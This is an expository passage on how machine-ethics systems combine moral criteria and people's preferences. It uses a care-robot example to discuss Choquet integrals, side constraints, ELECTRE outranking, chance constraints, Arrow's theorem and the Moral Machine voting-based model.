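But this correlation differs from the one in the admissions example. There, the same applicants tend to do well in mathematics and statistics, and the director treats both marks as evidence of one thing, scientific ability. In Schwartz's circle, the same people tend to care about benevolence and universalism, but this doesn't make an action that serves both values achieve less. If a volunteer helps a sick neighbour and protects a forest, the fact that people who care about neighbours often care about forests doesn't make the forest any less protected.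 Similarly, people rarely care about both power and universalism, but that doesn't make an action that serves both any better.

A stronger defence is that values in one wedge express a shared motivation, and satisfying the same motivation twice may bring diminishing returns. Someone who has just won a promotion may get less from an award than from an evening with friends. This is plausible as a claim about one person's satisfaction, and researchers could test it by asking people to choose between options that serve close values and options that serve distant ones. The coefficient of 0.25 would then be an estimate, which could differ between people. That estimate still wouldn't settle what a machine ought to do when the benefits go to different people, since satisfying one person's motivation is no reason to discount what another person receives.

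To justify a moral discount, the designers need to identify the good or harm that is counted under both criteria. In the care robot example, this depends on what the autonomy score measures. If Monitor gets 0.8 for autonomy because the patient remains free to refuse the medicine, that freedom does not replace control over the data sent to the nurse, so the low weight on Monitor's privacy score is a mistake. If both scores include control over the data, the designers could make it a separate criterion and remove it from the other two, after which a weighted mean might be good enough. Redefining criteria this way is often simpler than fitting a capacity, but it does not help with reinforcement, where two goods are worth more together.

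### Learning a capacity from choices

Designers who can't state a capacity can try to infer one from choices, as they would infer ordinary weights. Each preference again gives a linear inequality, because the Choquet integral, as Timonin explains, is linear in the capacity when the scores are known. If a nurse prefers Monitor to Call, the weights must satisfy

0.7μ(HA) − 0.1μ(HP) − 0.5μ(H) ≥ 0.2

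where H, A and P stand for health, autonomy and privacy. Analysts can add constraints for judgements about importance or interaction. If several capacities fit, they can use a further criterion, such as entropy, to choose among them. The program must also ensure that no set's weight falls when it gains a member. Comparing every set with the same set plus one criterion takes 5,120 inequalities for ten values.

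Health has the highest score in both options, so the nurse's inequality doesn't include the weights for autonomy alone, privacy alone, or those two without health. If the designers changed these weights from 0.35, 0.35 and 0.45 to 0.1, 0.1 and 0.6, the results for Monitor, Call and Remind would stay the same, but the interaction index for autonomy and privacy would rise from −0.275 to +0.05. A fitted capacity can therefore predict the observed choices perfectly and still misrepresent how the values interact. To avoid this, the designers need choices between options whose scores come in many different orders.

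Simpler models need less data. *k*-additivity sets all interactions among more than k criteria to zero, and the 54-number model is the case k = 2. This keeps every pair, including those that don't interact, and excludes a three-way interaction even if it is strong. Herin, Perny and Sokolovska (2024) let the data determine which interactions to keep. They first learn how the score on each criterion depends on the underlying facts, using specially chosen preference examples and flexible curves called splines. They then describe the capacity by its Möbius representation, which records what each set adds beyond all its smaller subsets:

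m(S) = Σ (−1)^(|S| − |T|) μ(T), where T runs over the subsets of S

For the care robot, the entry for autonomy and privacy is 0.45 − 0.35 − 0.35 = −0.25, and the entry for all three values is −0.05. The overall score is the sum of all the entries, each multiplied by the lowest score in its set. The program fits these entries to the observed preferences with a penalty on their absolute size, which pushes many of them to exactly zero. In numerical tests, Herin and colleagues report advantages over methods that don't seek a sparse representation and over methods that impose *k*-additivity in advance. These tests measure how well the methods recover preferences, so they support using this approach to describe what people want but not to correct it.

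Some researchers accept the limits of a weighted sum because it is simple and easy to interpret. *Learning the Value Systems of Societies from Preferences* (2025), which infers value systems from people's comparisons, uses only one positive weight per value for this reason. A patient can check a claim that health counts for half, whereas few could check 1,022 weights, or even 54. The drawback is that an overlap between values affects the weights without being visible in them. If nurses treat privacy as unimportant only when autonomy is secure, a weighted sum fitted mostly to cases where it is secure will give privacy a low weight everywhere, including for patients who have neither privacy nor autonomy.

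## Setting limits that a high total cannot override

Suppose the patient has told the robot not to share any readings. The designers could record this by cutting Monitor's privacy score from 0.1 to 0. Under equal weights, Monitor would then have a mean of 0.567, the same as Call, and a small improvement in its health score would put it ahead. No score on the scale means "not allowed". A Choquet integral can express the refusal only if every set of values without privacy has a weight of 0, but privacy would then be just as decisive for patients who have refused nothing.

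### Why rights and duties resist scoring

A weight implies that enough of one thing makes up for the loss of another. Many people don't think of rights that way. If a patient has a right to refuse treatment, the benefits of treatment don't cancel the refusal, however large they are. Robert Nozick called such rights side constraints, because they limit how anyone may pursue a goal and are not themselves goals. The difference matters when one breach would prevent others. A robot that tries to minimize broken confidences would reveal one patient's records to stop a careless colleague from revealing two patients' records, while a robot under a side constraint would not, even though more records would get out. Many duties are also all-or-nothing. The patient either agreed to the call or did not, and it is unclear what an autonomy score of 0.3 would measure.

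Baum, Hermanns and Speith (2019), in *Towards a Framework Combining Machine Ethics and Machine Explainability*, describe a hospital robot that has enough charge to resuscitate the patient in front of it but not to reach its charging station afterwards, and that expects several more emergencies. The expected total can be higher if the robot leaves to recharge. Raising the value of a life doesn't help, because that also raises the value of the later rescues. Baum and colleagues suppose that the robot ought to stay, partly because people who saw it turn away would stop trusting it, and they want explicit rules that forbid some actions in advance. A consequentialist can reply that lost trust is a bad consequence that belongs in the total. Baum and colleagues accept that this might work for a machine that was a full moral agent and could foresee such effects, but deny that present systems qualify.

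### Minimum scores

The simplest limit is a floor. The designers set a minimum tᵢ for each criterion, permit an option only if xᵢ ≥ tᵢ on every criterion, and rank the permitted options by some other operator, such as the mean. Floors of 0.2 on every criterion rule out Monitor, so the care robot calls the doctor. Floors of 0.35 also rule out Call, so the robot reminds the patient. Floors of 0.6 rule out every option.

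Each floor applies to one criterion, so nobody has to compare privacy with health to set it, and grades such as "poor" and "fair" are enough. But if the floor for privacy is 0.2, a score of 0.2 passes and one of 0.199 fails, so a tiny measurement error can decide the outcome. Any strict limit on a continuous scale has this defect, though designers can reduce the harm by having the robot consult a person when a score is close to the floor.

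Baum and colleagues propose a filter that uses ranked principles instead of numbers. The machine finds the principles that apply, keeps the highest-ranked ones and permits only the options that all of these allow. It then maximises utility among the permitted options and breaks any tie at random. For example, their hospital robot must answer an urgent request. If the request isn't urgent and the battery couldn't cover both the task and the trip back to the charger, the robot must recharge. Otherwise it may do either.

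### Strict priority

A lexicographic order compares options on the most important criterion and moves to the next only if they tie, much as a dictionary orders words letter by letter. The care robot calls the doctor if health comes first, monitors if autonomy does, and reminds if privacy does. The order of the remaining criteria makes no difference, because no two options tie on any criterion. Finely measured scores rarely tie, so a lexicographic order often ignores every criterion but the first.

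Giving one criterion absolute priority also lets a tiny difference on it outweigh everything else. If health comes first, an option that scores 0.901 for health and 0 for both autonomy and privacy beats one that scores 0.9 for health and 1 for the other two. Bonnemains, Saurel and Tessier (2018), in *Embedded ethics*, run into this problem in a model of a military drone. The drone can block a missile that threatens civilians and be destroyed, or it can go on to destroy a launcher that threatens an ammunition factory. Without a ranking of lives against goods, the utilitarian part of their model can't choose. Once they rank human lives above goods, it approves blocking the missile. Under this ranking, a slight injury would outweigh the loss of any number of factories. They concede that the ranking applies whatever the magnitudes, which could lead to questionable conclusions.

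No aggregation operator can reproduce a lexicographic order over continuous scores, a result that goes back to Gérard Debreu in 1954. The proof needs only two criteria:

1. Suppose a function u gives every option (x, y) a real number, with higher numbers for better options and x as the first criterion.
2. For each x, the option (x, 1) is better than (x, 0), so there is a gap between u(x, 0) and u(x, 1).
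3. If x′ is greater than x, then (x′, 0) is better than (x, 1), so the gap for x′ lies wholly above the gap for x.
4. Every gap contains a fraction, and since the gaps don't overlap, each x has a fraction of its own.
5. There are more real numbers between 0 and 1 than there are fractions, so this is impossible.

The proof fails if scores come in fixed steps. When scores are multiples of 0.05, the weights that make an ordered weighted average reproduce leximin also make a weighted mean reproduce the lexicographic order, as long as more important criteria get larger weights. Designers of learning agents sometimes imitate priority in the same way, by giving rewards very unequal weights.

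Treating small differences as ties keeps them from deciding the choice, but it can produce a cycle. Suppose health differences of up to 0.1 count as ties, autonomy breaks ties, and three options have health and autonomy scores of (0.80, 0.9), (0.88, 0.6) and (0.96, 0.3). The first beats the second on autonomy, the second beats the third on autonomy, and the third beats the first on health. It is safer to give health priority only up to a sufficient level. If any health score above 0.5 is good enough, all three of the care robot's options tie on health, and the robot chooses Monitor, which has the best autonomy score.

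### Evaluating, permitting and choosing

A ranking and a permission are different results. Monitor's top mean doesn't establish that monitoring is allowed, and a floor that permits two options doesn't say which is better. Baum and Slavkovik therefore divide a machine's moral reasoning into three stages:

1. Moral evaluation finds the features that matter in the context and how each option does on them.
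2. Moral assessment classifies the options as permissible, impermissible, obligatory and so on.
3. Moral decision selects one of the permissible options and carries it out. Efficiency or a user's preferences may count here.

Their content-moderation program gives these marks to the two ways of handling the "Napalm Girl" photograph:

| Option | Child's exposure | Public access | Historical record |
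|---|---|---|---|
| Censor | Favourable | Neutral | Unfavourable |
| Leave up | Unfavourable | Favourable | Favourable |

The marks alone don't determine what the program may do. Depending on the rule at the second stage, it may do either thing, only one of them, or neither:

| An option is permissible if it has … | Permitted |
|---|---|
| at least one favourable mark | Both |
| at least two favourable marks | Leave up |
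| a favourable mark for the historical record, which has priority | Leave up |
| a favourable mark for the child's exposure, which has priority | Censor |
| no unfavourable mark (a veto) | Neither |

Their rule lets one decisive consideration settle the verdict on each option, and under it neither option wins. This isn't strict priority in the usual sense, because the rule uses a different consideration for each option. A single order of importance would judge both options on the same consideration first, and in this case it would always permit one of them.

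A veto fits the second stage better than the first. Baum and Slavkovik require that a function combining moral values give a higher result whenever a favourable consideration is added. A veto does not meet this condition, because a forbidden option stays forbidden whatever is added. The condition is also too strong for any function limited to results between 0 and 1, since a result of 1 cannot go higher.

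When no option passes, they suggest that the machine might choose the least objectionable option, ask a person or put off acting. The designers still need an operator to find the least objectionable option, because a veto doesn't distinguish between the options it forbids.

### Outranking

Outranking methods apply vetoes to comparisons between options. Bernard Roy developed the first of them, ELECTRE, in France in the late 1960s. Bouyssou, in *Outranking Methods*, explains its simplest version, in which option x outranks option y if two conditions hold:

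- Concordance: the criteria on which x scores at least as high as y have a combined weight of at least s.
- Non-discordance: on no criterion does x fall short of y by more than a veto threshold v.

With equal weights and s = 0.6, any two of the care robot's three values form a majority. So without vetoes, the pairwise wins that led to a tie under Copeland's rule become outranking relations.

| Relation | Values in favour | Their combined weight | Shortfall on the other value |
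|---|---|---|---|
| Monitor outranks Remind | Health, autonomy | 0.67 | 0.45 (privacy) |
| Remind outranks Call | Autonomy, privacy | 0.67 | 0.45 (health) |
| Call outranks Monitor | Health, privacy | 0.67 | 0.50 (autonomy) |

These relations form a cycle, as majority votes among people can. If the robot compares two options and then compares the winner with the third, its choice depends on which two it compares first. It chooses Call if it starts with Monitor and Remind, but Monitor if it starts with Remind and Call. A veto threshold of 0.4 removes all three relations. The reverse relations already lack a majority, so no two options remain comparable.

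*Electre Methods* (Figueira, Greco and colleagues, 2010) distinguishes incomparable options from equal ones, calling a pair incomparable only when there are no clear reasons to prefer either option or to treat them as equivalent. This distinction fits the argument from small improvements, since raising Monitor's privacy score to 0.12 leaves it incomparable with both other options.

The weights here act as votes rather than as rates for trading one criterion against another. Bouyssou points out that their exact values don't matter so long as the same groups of criteria win. For example, weights of 0.4, 0.3 and 0.3 would leave the table's relations unchanged. To set a veto threshold, he suggests imagining an option that is better than its rival on every criterion but one, where it is among the worst and the rival among the best. If people still find it at least as good as the rival, that criterion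 needs no veto. Otherwise, the analyst narrows the gap on that criterion until they do, and sets the threshold slightly above that gap. The analyst also needs to decide whether a shortfall exactly equal to the threshold, v, triggers the veto. Bouyssou's explanation allows such a shortfall, but his formula blocks it, and with v at 0.45 two of the robot's three relations depend on which rule is used.

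Figueira and colleagues use an example to show how ELECTRE differs from a weighted mean. On four equally weighted criteria scored out of 10, one option has 9.5, 9.5, 8.1 and 5.4, and another has 8.3, 8.3, 7.3 and 8.5. The first has the higher mean, 8.125 against 8.1, because its leads on three criteria total 3.2 points and its deficit on the fourth is 3.1. In ELECTRE, a veto threshold of 3 on that criterion prevents the first option from outranking the second. The means are also sensitive to small changes, since raising the second option's 7.3 to 7.5 would give it the higher mean. ELECTRE can avoid this sensitivity by treating differences of up to, say, 1 point as insignificant.

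ELECTRE's veto, however, depends on the gap between two options' scores. With a veto threshold of 0.4, Monitor's privacy score of 0.1 prevents it from outranking Remind, which scores 0.55, but would not prevent it from outranking Call, which scores 0.4. If privacy is a right, another option's low score does not make violating it more acceptable, so a floor on the privacy score represents the right better.

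PROMETHEE, a related family of methods, credits each option for the criteria on which it beats each rival, subtracts the credit its rivals get against it, and ranks the options by the result. This method avoids cycles and incomparability but has no veto. If credit grows in proportion to the difference in scores, the ranking is the same as the weighted mean's.

### What a machine can do when no option wins

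ELECTRE handles such cases by returning a shortlist, called the kernel. No option on the shortlist outranks another on it, and every option left out is outranked by at least one on it. Options in a cycle count as one option. For the care robot, the shortlist contains all three options whether they form a cycle or are incomparable, so it does not narrow the robot's choice.

Removing one option can also change whether another is shortlisted. With a veto threshold of 0.48, the only change is that Call no longer outranks Monitor. The shortlist is Monitor and Call, because Monitor eliminates Remind, and Remind was the only option that outranked Call. If the link to the nurse fails and Monitor becomes unavailable, the shortlist is Remind alone. The robot might therefore call the doctor when it can monitor, but not when it can't. Figueira and colleagues accept that such reversals occur and say they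 show that the comparison is fragile. They see the method as a way for an analyst and a decision maker to explore a problem, not as a way to discover the one right answer. This defence is reasonable when two people can discuss the result, but it helps less when a robot is alone with a patient at night.

Sorting methods in the ELECTRE family compare options with fixed reference points instead of with each other. Suppose the designers define a barely acceptable option as scoring 0.5 for health, 0.4 for autonomy and 0.3 for privacy, and require each real option to outrank it, with a veto threshold of 0.15. Remind passes easily, and Call passes because it falls only 0.1 short on autonomy, but Monitor fails because it falls 0.2 short on privacy. The robot can then choose between Call and Remind by their mean scores, and adding or removing an option can't change which of the others pass.

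If the options remain incomparable, asking the nurse is better than picking at random, because incomparability means that the designers have left a conflict between values unsettled. If nobody answers, the robot needs a default, and an action that is easy to reverse is a sensible one. Here that favours Remind, provided that an hour's delay is safe.

### Hard and soft constraints

*Embedding Ethical Principles in Collective Decision Support Systems* (Greene, Rossi and colleagues, 2016) proposes using ethical principles to limit the outcomes that people and machines can reach when they decide together, because combining their preferences can produce an unethical choice even when they all agree. Basic ethical laws become hard constraints, which every permitted action must satisfy. Other rules become soft constraints, which can be satisfied to different degrees and overridden by a good enough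 overall result. The rules can have priorities and depend on context, and a separate procedure resolves conflicts between them. For the care robot, a ban on sending readings to strangers could be a hard constraint, while a rule against calling the doctor without consent could be a soft one that is overridden when the patient's life is in danger.

This research programme has not yet produced a tested system, and Greene and colleagues acknowledge several difficulties. A rule can give an unacceptable result in a case its designers didn't foresee, or no result at all. Greene and colleagues cite Aristotle's view that a good judge needs equity, the ability to correct or supplement the law in such cases, but they don't yet know how to program it. They also point out that a rule such as "don't lie" isn't defined in terms of machine movements, so the machine has to recognise which of its messages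 would be lies. A hard constraint can therefore fail if the software misjudges what counts as a breach.

### Ethical metrics without limits

In *Information-Theoretic Aggregation of Ethical Attributes in Simulated-Command*, Akay, Tolley and Abbass (2025) propose a method for military simulations that ranks options without setting limits. They want to test autonomous systems in far more simulated situations than people could judge one by one. A person first approves the ethical metrics. The program then combines them in a weighted sum, deriving the weights from how much each metric varies, and the person chooses among a few options at the end. Akay and colleagues leave it to the human commander to apply principles that nobody can measure.

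They illustrate this with an autonomous weapon in two invented scenarios, scored for force protection (the military advantage of engaging) and proportionality. Scenario 1 averages 15 and 4 on these, and Scenario 2 averages 8 and 10. They try three ways of setting the weights:

| Method | Force protection | Proportionality | Scenario 1 | Scenario 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Entropy of the variances | 0.54 | 0.46 | 9.94 | 8.92 |
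| Distance from an expert's expectations | 0.07 | 0.93 | 4.77 | 9.86 |
| Entropy compared with the other metric | 0.50 | 0.50 | 9.5 | 9.0 |

The favoured scenario depends on the method, and each method has a flaw. Akay and colleagues say that a metric should count for less if its variance is similar for every option. But entropy is highest when the variances are equal, so the first method gives such a metric more weight. Using 1 minus the entropy in bits would match their stated aim, and it gives weights of about 0.38 and 0.62, which put Scenario 2 ahead by 9.25 to 8.15. The method based on an expert's expectations gives a metric more weight the further the simulation departs from them, so a metric that matched the expert's predictions exactly would get no weight. The last method always gives two metrics equal weights, because its formula produces the same number for both.

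A criterion can be important even if it doesn't vary between options. Akay and colleagues write that if casualties are high in every scenario, they contribute less to the decision and should have less weight. This is true for ranking the options, since a constant can't separate them. But uniformly high casualties are a strong reason to reject every option, and rejecting them all requires a limit. The example mentions limits, including a minimum accuracy of 88 per cent for the target classifier, but the weighted sums don't use them. The commander makes the final choice, which offers some protection if the shortlist includes an acceptable option. Akay and colleagues also suggest a use without that protection, in which an autonomous system derives the weights and decides whether to fire.

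### When a breach is only possible

All these limits require the machine to determine whether an action would breach them, but usually it can only estimate a probability. The hospital robot described by Baum and colleagues must answer urgent requests, but it isn't told which requests are urgent, because patients might exaggerate to get attention sooner.

If a breach is infinitely worse than any ordinary loss, a one-in-a-billion chance of it is also infinitely worse, since any fraction of infinity is infinite. The care robot would have to minimise the chance of a privacy breach before considering anything else, and even a spoken reminder carries some chance that a visitor will overhear. If the limit rules out only actions that are certain to cause a breach, it almost never applies. Huemer (2010) argues on such grounds in *Lexical Priority and the Problem of Risk* that theories of strict priority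 risk becoming either absurdly demanding or irrelevant. *Moral priorities under risk* (2020) argues instead that such theories can give satisfactory guidance in risky situations.

An obvious compromise is to set a maximum probability. Greene and colleagues propose this in the form of chance constraints, which engineers already use in planning under uncertainty:

maximise the expected score, subject to P(breach) ≤ ε

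If ε is 0.01, the robot may take an action with a 0.5 per cent chance of leaking the readings, but not one with a 2 per cent chance. The formula does not favour lower risks once they are below the limit, so the expected score should also include the risk.

Huemer raises the difficulty that any limit of this kind can permit each of two actions but not the pair. Two independent actions that each have a 0.9 per cent chance of a breach are each within a 1 per cent limit, but together they exceed it, with a 1.8 per cent chance of at least one breach. A robot that takes an independent 0.5 per cent risk of a breach every day stays within a daily limit of 1 per cent, yet over a year it has an 84 per cent chance of at least one breach.

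The designers can instead apply the limit to the robot's whole plan for the year. To keep the yearly chance within 1 per cent, the daily risk must then average no more than about 1 in 36,000. That is hard to verify, since it would take roughly 109,000 trial days without a breach to be 95 per cent confident that the risk was so low. The designers must also decide whose risk the limit covers. If 10,000 robots each have a 1 per cent chance of a breach in a year, about 100 patients a year will suffer one. A hospital group might reasonably want a limit on that total. But if the limit protects a right, that right belongs to each patient, and a patient's protection shouldn't depend on how many robots the manufacturer has sold.

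## Combining many people's rankings of the options

Suppose that no limit excludes any of the care robot's three options, and that the robot must follow the wishes of three people who disagree. The nurse thinks only about health, a relative only about autonomy, and the patient only about privacy. Going by the scores so far, they rank the options like this:

| Person | First | Second | Third |
|---|---|---|---|
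| Nurse | Call | Monitor | Remind |
| Relative | Monitor | Remind | Call |
| Patient | Remind | Call | Monitor |

These rankings don't show how large the gaps between options are or whether the patient feels more strongly than the nurse. The mean and the minimum need this information, so the designers have to use voting rules instead.

### Voting rules and majority cycles

Plurality rule picks the option ranked first on the most ballots. The Borda count gives each option one point for every option ranked below it on each ballot and picks the one with the highest total. The Marquis de Condorcet, who argued with Borda about this in the 18th century, preferred the option that would win a majority vote against each of the others. This option is now called the Condorcet winner.

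The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Voting Methods* has an example with 21 voters in which these rules pick three different winners:

| Voters | Ranking |
|---|---|
| 3 | A, B, C, D |
| 5 | A, C, B, D |
| 7 | B, D, C, A |
| 6 | C, B, D, A |

A wins under plurality with 8 first places, although the other 13 voters rank it last. B wins the Borda count with 44 points, against 38 for C, 24 for A and 20 for D. C is the Condorcet winner, since it beats A by 13 to 8, B by 11 to 10 and D by 14 to 7. Borda's supporters reply that margins should count as well as victories. B loses to C by one vote, and every voter prefers B to D.

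None of these rules settles the care robot's case. Each option has one first place and 3 Borda points, and none is a Condorcet winner, because two of the three people prefer Monitor to Remind, two prefer Remind to Call, and two prefer Call to Monitor. This Condorcet cycle has the same form as the outranking cycle among the robot's three values, because each person here cares about one value.

The economist Duncan Black showed that majority preferences don't cycle if the options can be placed on a line so that, on either side of their favourite, each person likes options less the further away they are. Such preferences are called single-peaked. Morreau (2014), in *Notes to Arrow's Theorem*, points out that the rankings in Condorcet's paradox are not single-peaked. Under single-peaked preferences, the middle of three options is never anyone's last choice, but in Condorcet's paradox each option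 is someone's last choice.

### Arrow's theorem

Condorcet, Borda and their successors examined particular rules. Kenneth Arrow instead listed properties that a rule ought to have and asked which rules have them all. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Arrow’s Theorem* (2014) explains, he considered functions that take a ranking of the options from each person, with ties allowed, and return a social preference between every two options. His conditions, in their modern form, are:

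1. Unrestricted domain: the function accepts every possible combination of rankings.
2. Social ordering: the result is always a complete ranking, perhaps with ties, and never a cycle.
3. Weak Pareto: if everyone strictly prefers x to y, the result ranks x above y.
4. Independence of irrelevant alternatives: the result's order of x and y depends only on how each person orders x and y.
5. Non-dictatorship: there is no person whose strict preferences the result follows for every pair of options and every combination of rankings.

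Arrow proved that no function meets all five conditions if there are at least three options and a finite number of people greater than one.

Majority voting on pairs fails the second condition because it can produce cycles, and the Borda count fails the fourth. Suppose three members of a hospital committee rank Monitor first, Call second and Remind third, while two rank Call first, Monitor second and Remind third. Monitor wins by 8 points to 7. If those two members move Monitor to last place, Monitor drops to 6 points and Call wins with 7, even though nobody has changed their ranking of Monitor relative to Call.

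The two members would therefore gain by ranking Monitor lower than they really do. Allan Gibbard and Mark Satterthwaite proved in the 1970s that if a voting rule always returns a single winner and at least three options can win, either one person dictates the result or someone can sometimes gain by submitting a false ranking.

Arrow's result depends on his decision to use rankings alone. He thought it made no sense to add one person's utility to another's, so he gave his functions no information about the strength of preferences. Amartya Sen later extended the framework to include this information. If designers have scores that are comparable between people, they can take the mean and avoid cycles, but they must justify comparing people's scores, as they had to justify comparing health with privacy.

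### A voting system for self-driving cars

Voting on moral dilemmas also has practical obstacles. A car whose brakes have failed can't hold a referendum, and nobody could rank in advance the endless variety of accidents it might face. Noothigattu, Gaikwad and colleagues (2017), in *A Voting-Based System for Ethical Decision Making*, propose to let models of the voters vote instead. Their method has four steps:

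1. Ask each person to compare pairs of outcomes.
2. Use the answers to learn a model of that person's preferences over all possible outcomes.
3. Combine the models into a single summary model.
4. When a dilemma arises, apply a voting rule to the rankings that the summary model predicts for the outcomes at hand.

They intend the last step only for cases where every technical way of avoiding the dilemma has failed and the law doesn't settle it.

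The data came from Moral Machine, a website that showed visitors 13 dilemmas per session. In each, a car's brakes had failed and the visitor chose which of two groups would die. The data set contains 18,254,285 comparisons by 1,303,778 people. The program describes each outcome by 23 features: the total number of victims, the number of each of 20 types (such as elderly men, female doctors and dogs), whether they are passengers or pedestrians, and whether they are crossing legally.

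The second step gives each voter a weight for each feature. If x is the list of an outcome's features and β the list of a voter's weights, then β·x is the sum of the features, each multiplied by its weight. The model assumes that the voter's utility for x varies randomly around β·x according to a normal distribution with variance ½. The probability that the voter prefers x to z is then

P(x preferred to z) = Φ(β·x − β·z)

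where Φ is the cumulative standard normal distribution. If the two sums are equal, the probability is one half, and if the first is larger by 1, it is about 84 per cent. The program looks for the weights that make the voter's actual answers most probable.

Each voter's model is a weighted sum, so it can't exactly represent the belief that a car must never swerve into people who are crossing legally.

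For the third step, Noothigattu and colleagues average all the voters' weights, because a car can't evaluate over a million models in a fraction of a second. They show that no other model of this kind gives each outcome a utility closer to the mean of the voters' utilities.

### How the vote reduces to one calculation

Noothigattu and colleagues prove that the choice of voting rule in the fourth step hardly matters, using a relation they call swap-dominance. Option a swap-dominates option b if, for every ranking that places a above b, at least as many voters hold that ranking as hold the same ranking with a and b exchanged.

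In the summary model, the outcome with the highest averaged sum swap-dominates all the others. It therefore wins, or at least ties for first place, under any voting rule that treats all voters alike, treats all options alike, and never makes a winner lose because some voters moved it up. Plurality, the Borda count and Copeland's rule all qualify. So the car calculates one weighted sum for each outcome and picks the largest, without needing to count votes.

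### What the accuracy figures measure

Noothigattu and colleagues first tested the method on simulated voters whose true weights they knew. With 20 voters, 10 features and 5 options, the learned models gave the right winner 84.3 per cent of the time after 30 comparisons per voter, and 92.4 per cent after 100. In a separate test of the averaging step, accuracy rose to 93.9 per cent as the number of voters increased.

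Noothigattu and colleagues tested their summary model on the Moral Machine data. They drew rankings at random from the individual voters' models, applied the Borda count to them, and checked whether the summary model chose the same winner. Over 3,000 test dilemmas, it did so 98.2 per cent of the time with two options and 95.1 per cent with ten. These figures measure how much is lost by averaging the individual models, but not whether those models match the people. The researchers acknowledge that nobody knows what the 1.3 million voters would have chosen together.

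The individual models may be unreliable, because each has 23 weights and voters answered only about 14 comparisons each on average. With so few answers, some set of weights usually fits all of them, and multiplying those weights by ten makes the answers more probable still. The weights therefore have no best size, and the size a voter ends up with depends on when the program stops or how it penalises large weights. This affects the result because a voter whose weights are twice as large counts twice as much in the average.

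Better data help the models predict people's choices. Noothigattu and colleagues describe a related project that allocates donated food in Pittsburgh, where the few dozen participants were donors, recipients, volunteers and staff who knew the work. Many of them answered up to 100 comparisons, and the models predicted their choices with roughly 90 per cent accuracy. Noothigattu and colleagues also concede that the choice of features is contentious, since it's doubtful that gender or profession should affect who lives, and that the Moral Machine dilemmas leave out probabilities and degrees of harm.

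### Two ways for one option to beat another

Swap-dominance is a demanding relation, and the agreement between voting rules may depend on it. *Classes of Aggregation Rules for Ethical Decision Making in Automated Systems* (Fioravanti, Rahwan and Tohmé, 2022) studies two weaker relations in the same setting. Each voting rule takes as input a permutation process, which assigns a probability to each possible ranking of every finite set of options. This probability can be read as the share of voters who hold that ranking. The process is consistent if deleting an option from the rankings of a larger set gives the same probabilities that the process assigns to the smaller set.

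Option a majority-dominates option b if at least as many voters rank a above b as rank b above a. Option a position-dominates b if, for every position j, at least as many voters place a in position j or better as place b there. Majority dominance can produce cycles, whereas position dominance avoids them but may leave two options incomparable.

The two relations can also give opposite answers, as in this example, which Fioravanti and colleagues take from earlier work:

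| Share of voters | Ranking |
|---|---|
| 4/11 | a, b, c |
| 2/11 | b, a, c |
| 3/11 | b, c, a |
| 2/11 | c, a, b |

With eleven voters, a beats b by 6 votes to 5 and beats c by the same margin, so a is the Condorcet winner. But b position-dominates a, because it has 5 first places to a's 4 and 9 places in the top two to a's 8. b therefore wins under plurality and under the Borda count, where it scores 14 points to a's 12. Neither swap-dominates the other, because more voters hold the ranking a, b, c than b, a, c, which favours a, but three voters hold b, c, a and none holds a, c, b, which favours b.

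### Which rules respect these relations

Fioravanti and colleagues call a voting rule efficient if, whenever it selects an option, it also selects every option that dominates it. A strongly efficient rule must also reject any option that another dominates without being dominated in return. When voters may rank the options in any order, majority dominance can form cycles, so no rule can be strongly efficient with respect to it, and few are even efficient. The rules of Black, Dodgson, Young, Kemeny, Nanson and Fishburn are not efficient, and neither is minimax, which picks the option whose worst defeat is smallest.

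In one of their counterexamples, three voters rank five options as a, b, c, d, e; as e, d, a, c, b; and as b, c, d, e, a. Black's rule picks the Condorcet winner if there is one, and otherwise the option with the most Borda-style points. There is no Condorcet winner here and b has the most points, so the rule selects b and not a, although a majority prefers a to b.

This is hardly a fault in Black's rule. In this example b loses only to a, while a loses to both d and e. An efficient rule that selected b would also have to select a, then d and e because they beat a, and then c because it beats d. It would return all five options, so it would not narrow the machine's choice. The one rule that Fioravanti and colleagues show to be efficient on all rankings works this way. It returns the smallest group of options whose members each beat every option outside the group.

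Position dominance is easier to respect. Every rule that gives points for positions is efficient if a lower position never earns more points than a higher one, and strongly efficient if each position earns fewer points than the one above.

### When all the rules agree

A process is compatible if dominance ranks every finite set of options, with ties allowed but no cycles or incomparable pairs. Under a consistent process that is compatible for majority dominance, the seven rules that failed become strongly efficient, and they all pick the options that beat or tie with every other option.

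Under position dominance, removing one option can also change the order of the others. If option c becomes unavailable to the eleven voters, six have a in first place and five have b, so the Borda count switches from b to a, although c was last by either measure. Fioravanti and colleagues therefore define strong compatibility, which requires the order of any two options to stay the same whatever other options are present. This also removes the conflict between majorities and positions, because the two relations coincide when only two options remain, and strong compatibility then requires them to coincide in larger sets.

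Given a consistent and strongly compatible process, Fioravanti and colleagues prove two main results:

- Every strongly efficient rule selects exactly the options that dominate or tie with all the others.
- Every strongly efficient rule is stable. If some of the winners remain after other options drop out, the rule selects those same winners and no others from the reduced set.

Stability would prevent the reversals that min-max normalisation and the analytic hierarchy process can cause. Fioravanti and colleagues also show that strong compatibility is easy to obtain. It holds under both relations if the options' utilities are independent random draws from one family of distributions, such as the normal or Poisson, with a single parameter that differs between options. The machine then only has to find the option with the best parameter. They conclude that a designer can defend the machine's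 choice by citing the good properties of all the rules that would have made the same choice.

### Where the agreement comes from

That conclusion is too strong, because the agreement comes from the model and not from the voters. If each option has one parameter μ and the utilities are normal with variance ½, the share of voters who prefer x to z is Φ(μₓ − μ_z), which exceeds one half exactly when μₓ is greater than μ_z. Majority preference in the model therefore follows the order of the μ values and can never form a cycle, whatever the voters' actual preferences are.

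A summary model can miss a cycle in the combined preferences of the nurse, the relative and the patient. Suppose each has a model with mean utilities of 2, 1 and 0 for their first, second and third choices. The nurse and the relative each prefer Monitor to Remind with a probability of 84 per cent, and the patient does so with a probability of 2 per cent. On average, about 57 per cent of their votes go to Monitor over Remind. By the same calculation, about 57 per cent go to Remind over Call and 57 per cent to Call over Monitor, which completes the cycle. But the average utility of each option is 1, so the summary model predicts a 50–50 split on every pair and therefore a three-way tie.

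A rule can avoid Arrow's impossibility result if it only has to handle a restricted set of rankings. Black's condition, that people's rankings are single-peaked, is one such restriction, and a designer can check whether it holds. In the voting system for cars, the summary model meets its own condition because the designers built it to, so meeting the condition is not evidence about the voters.

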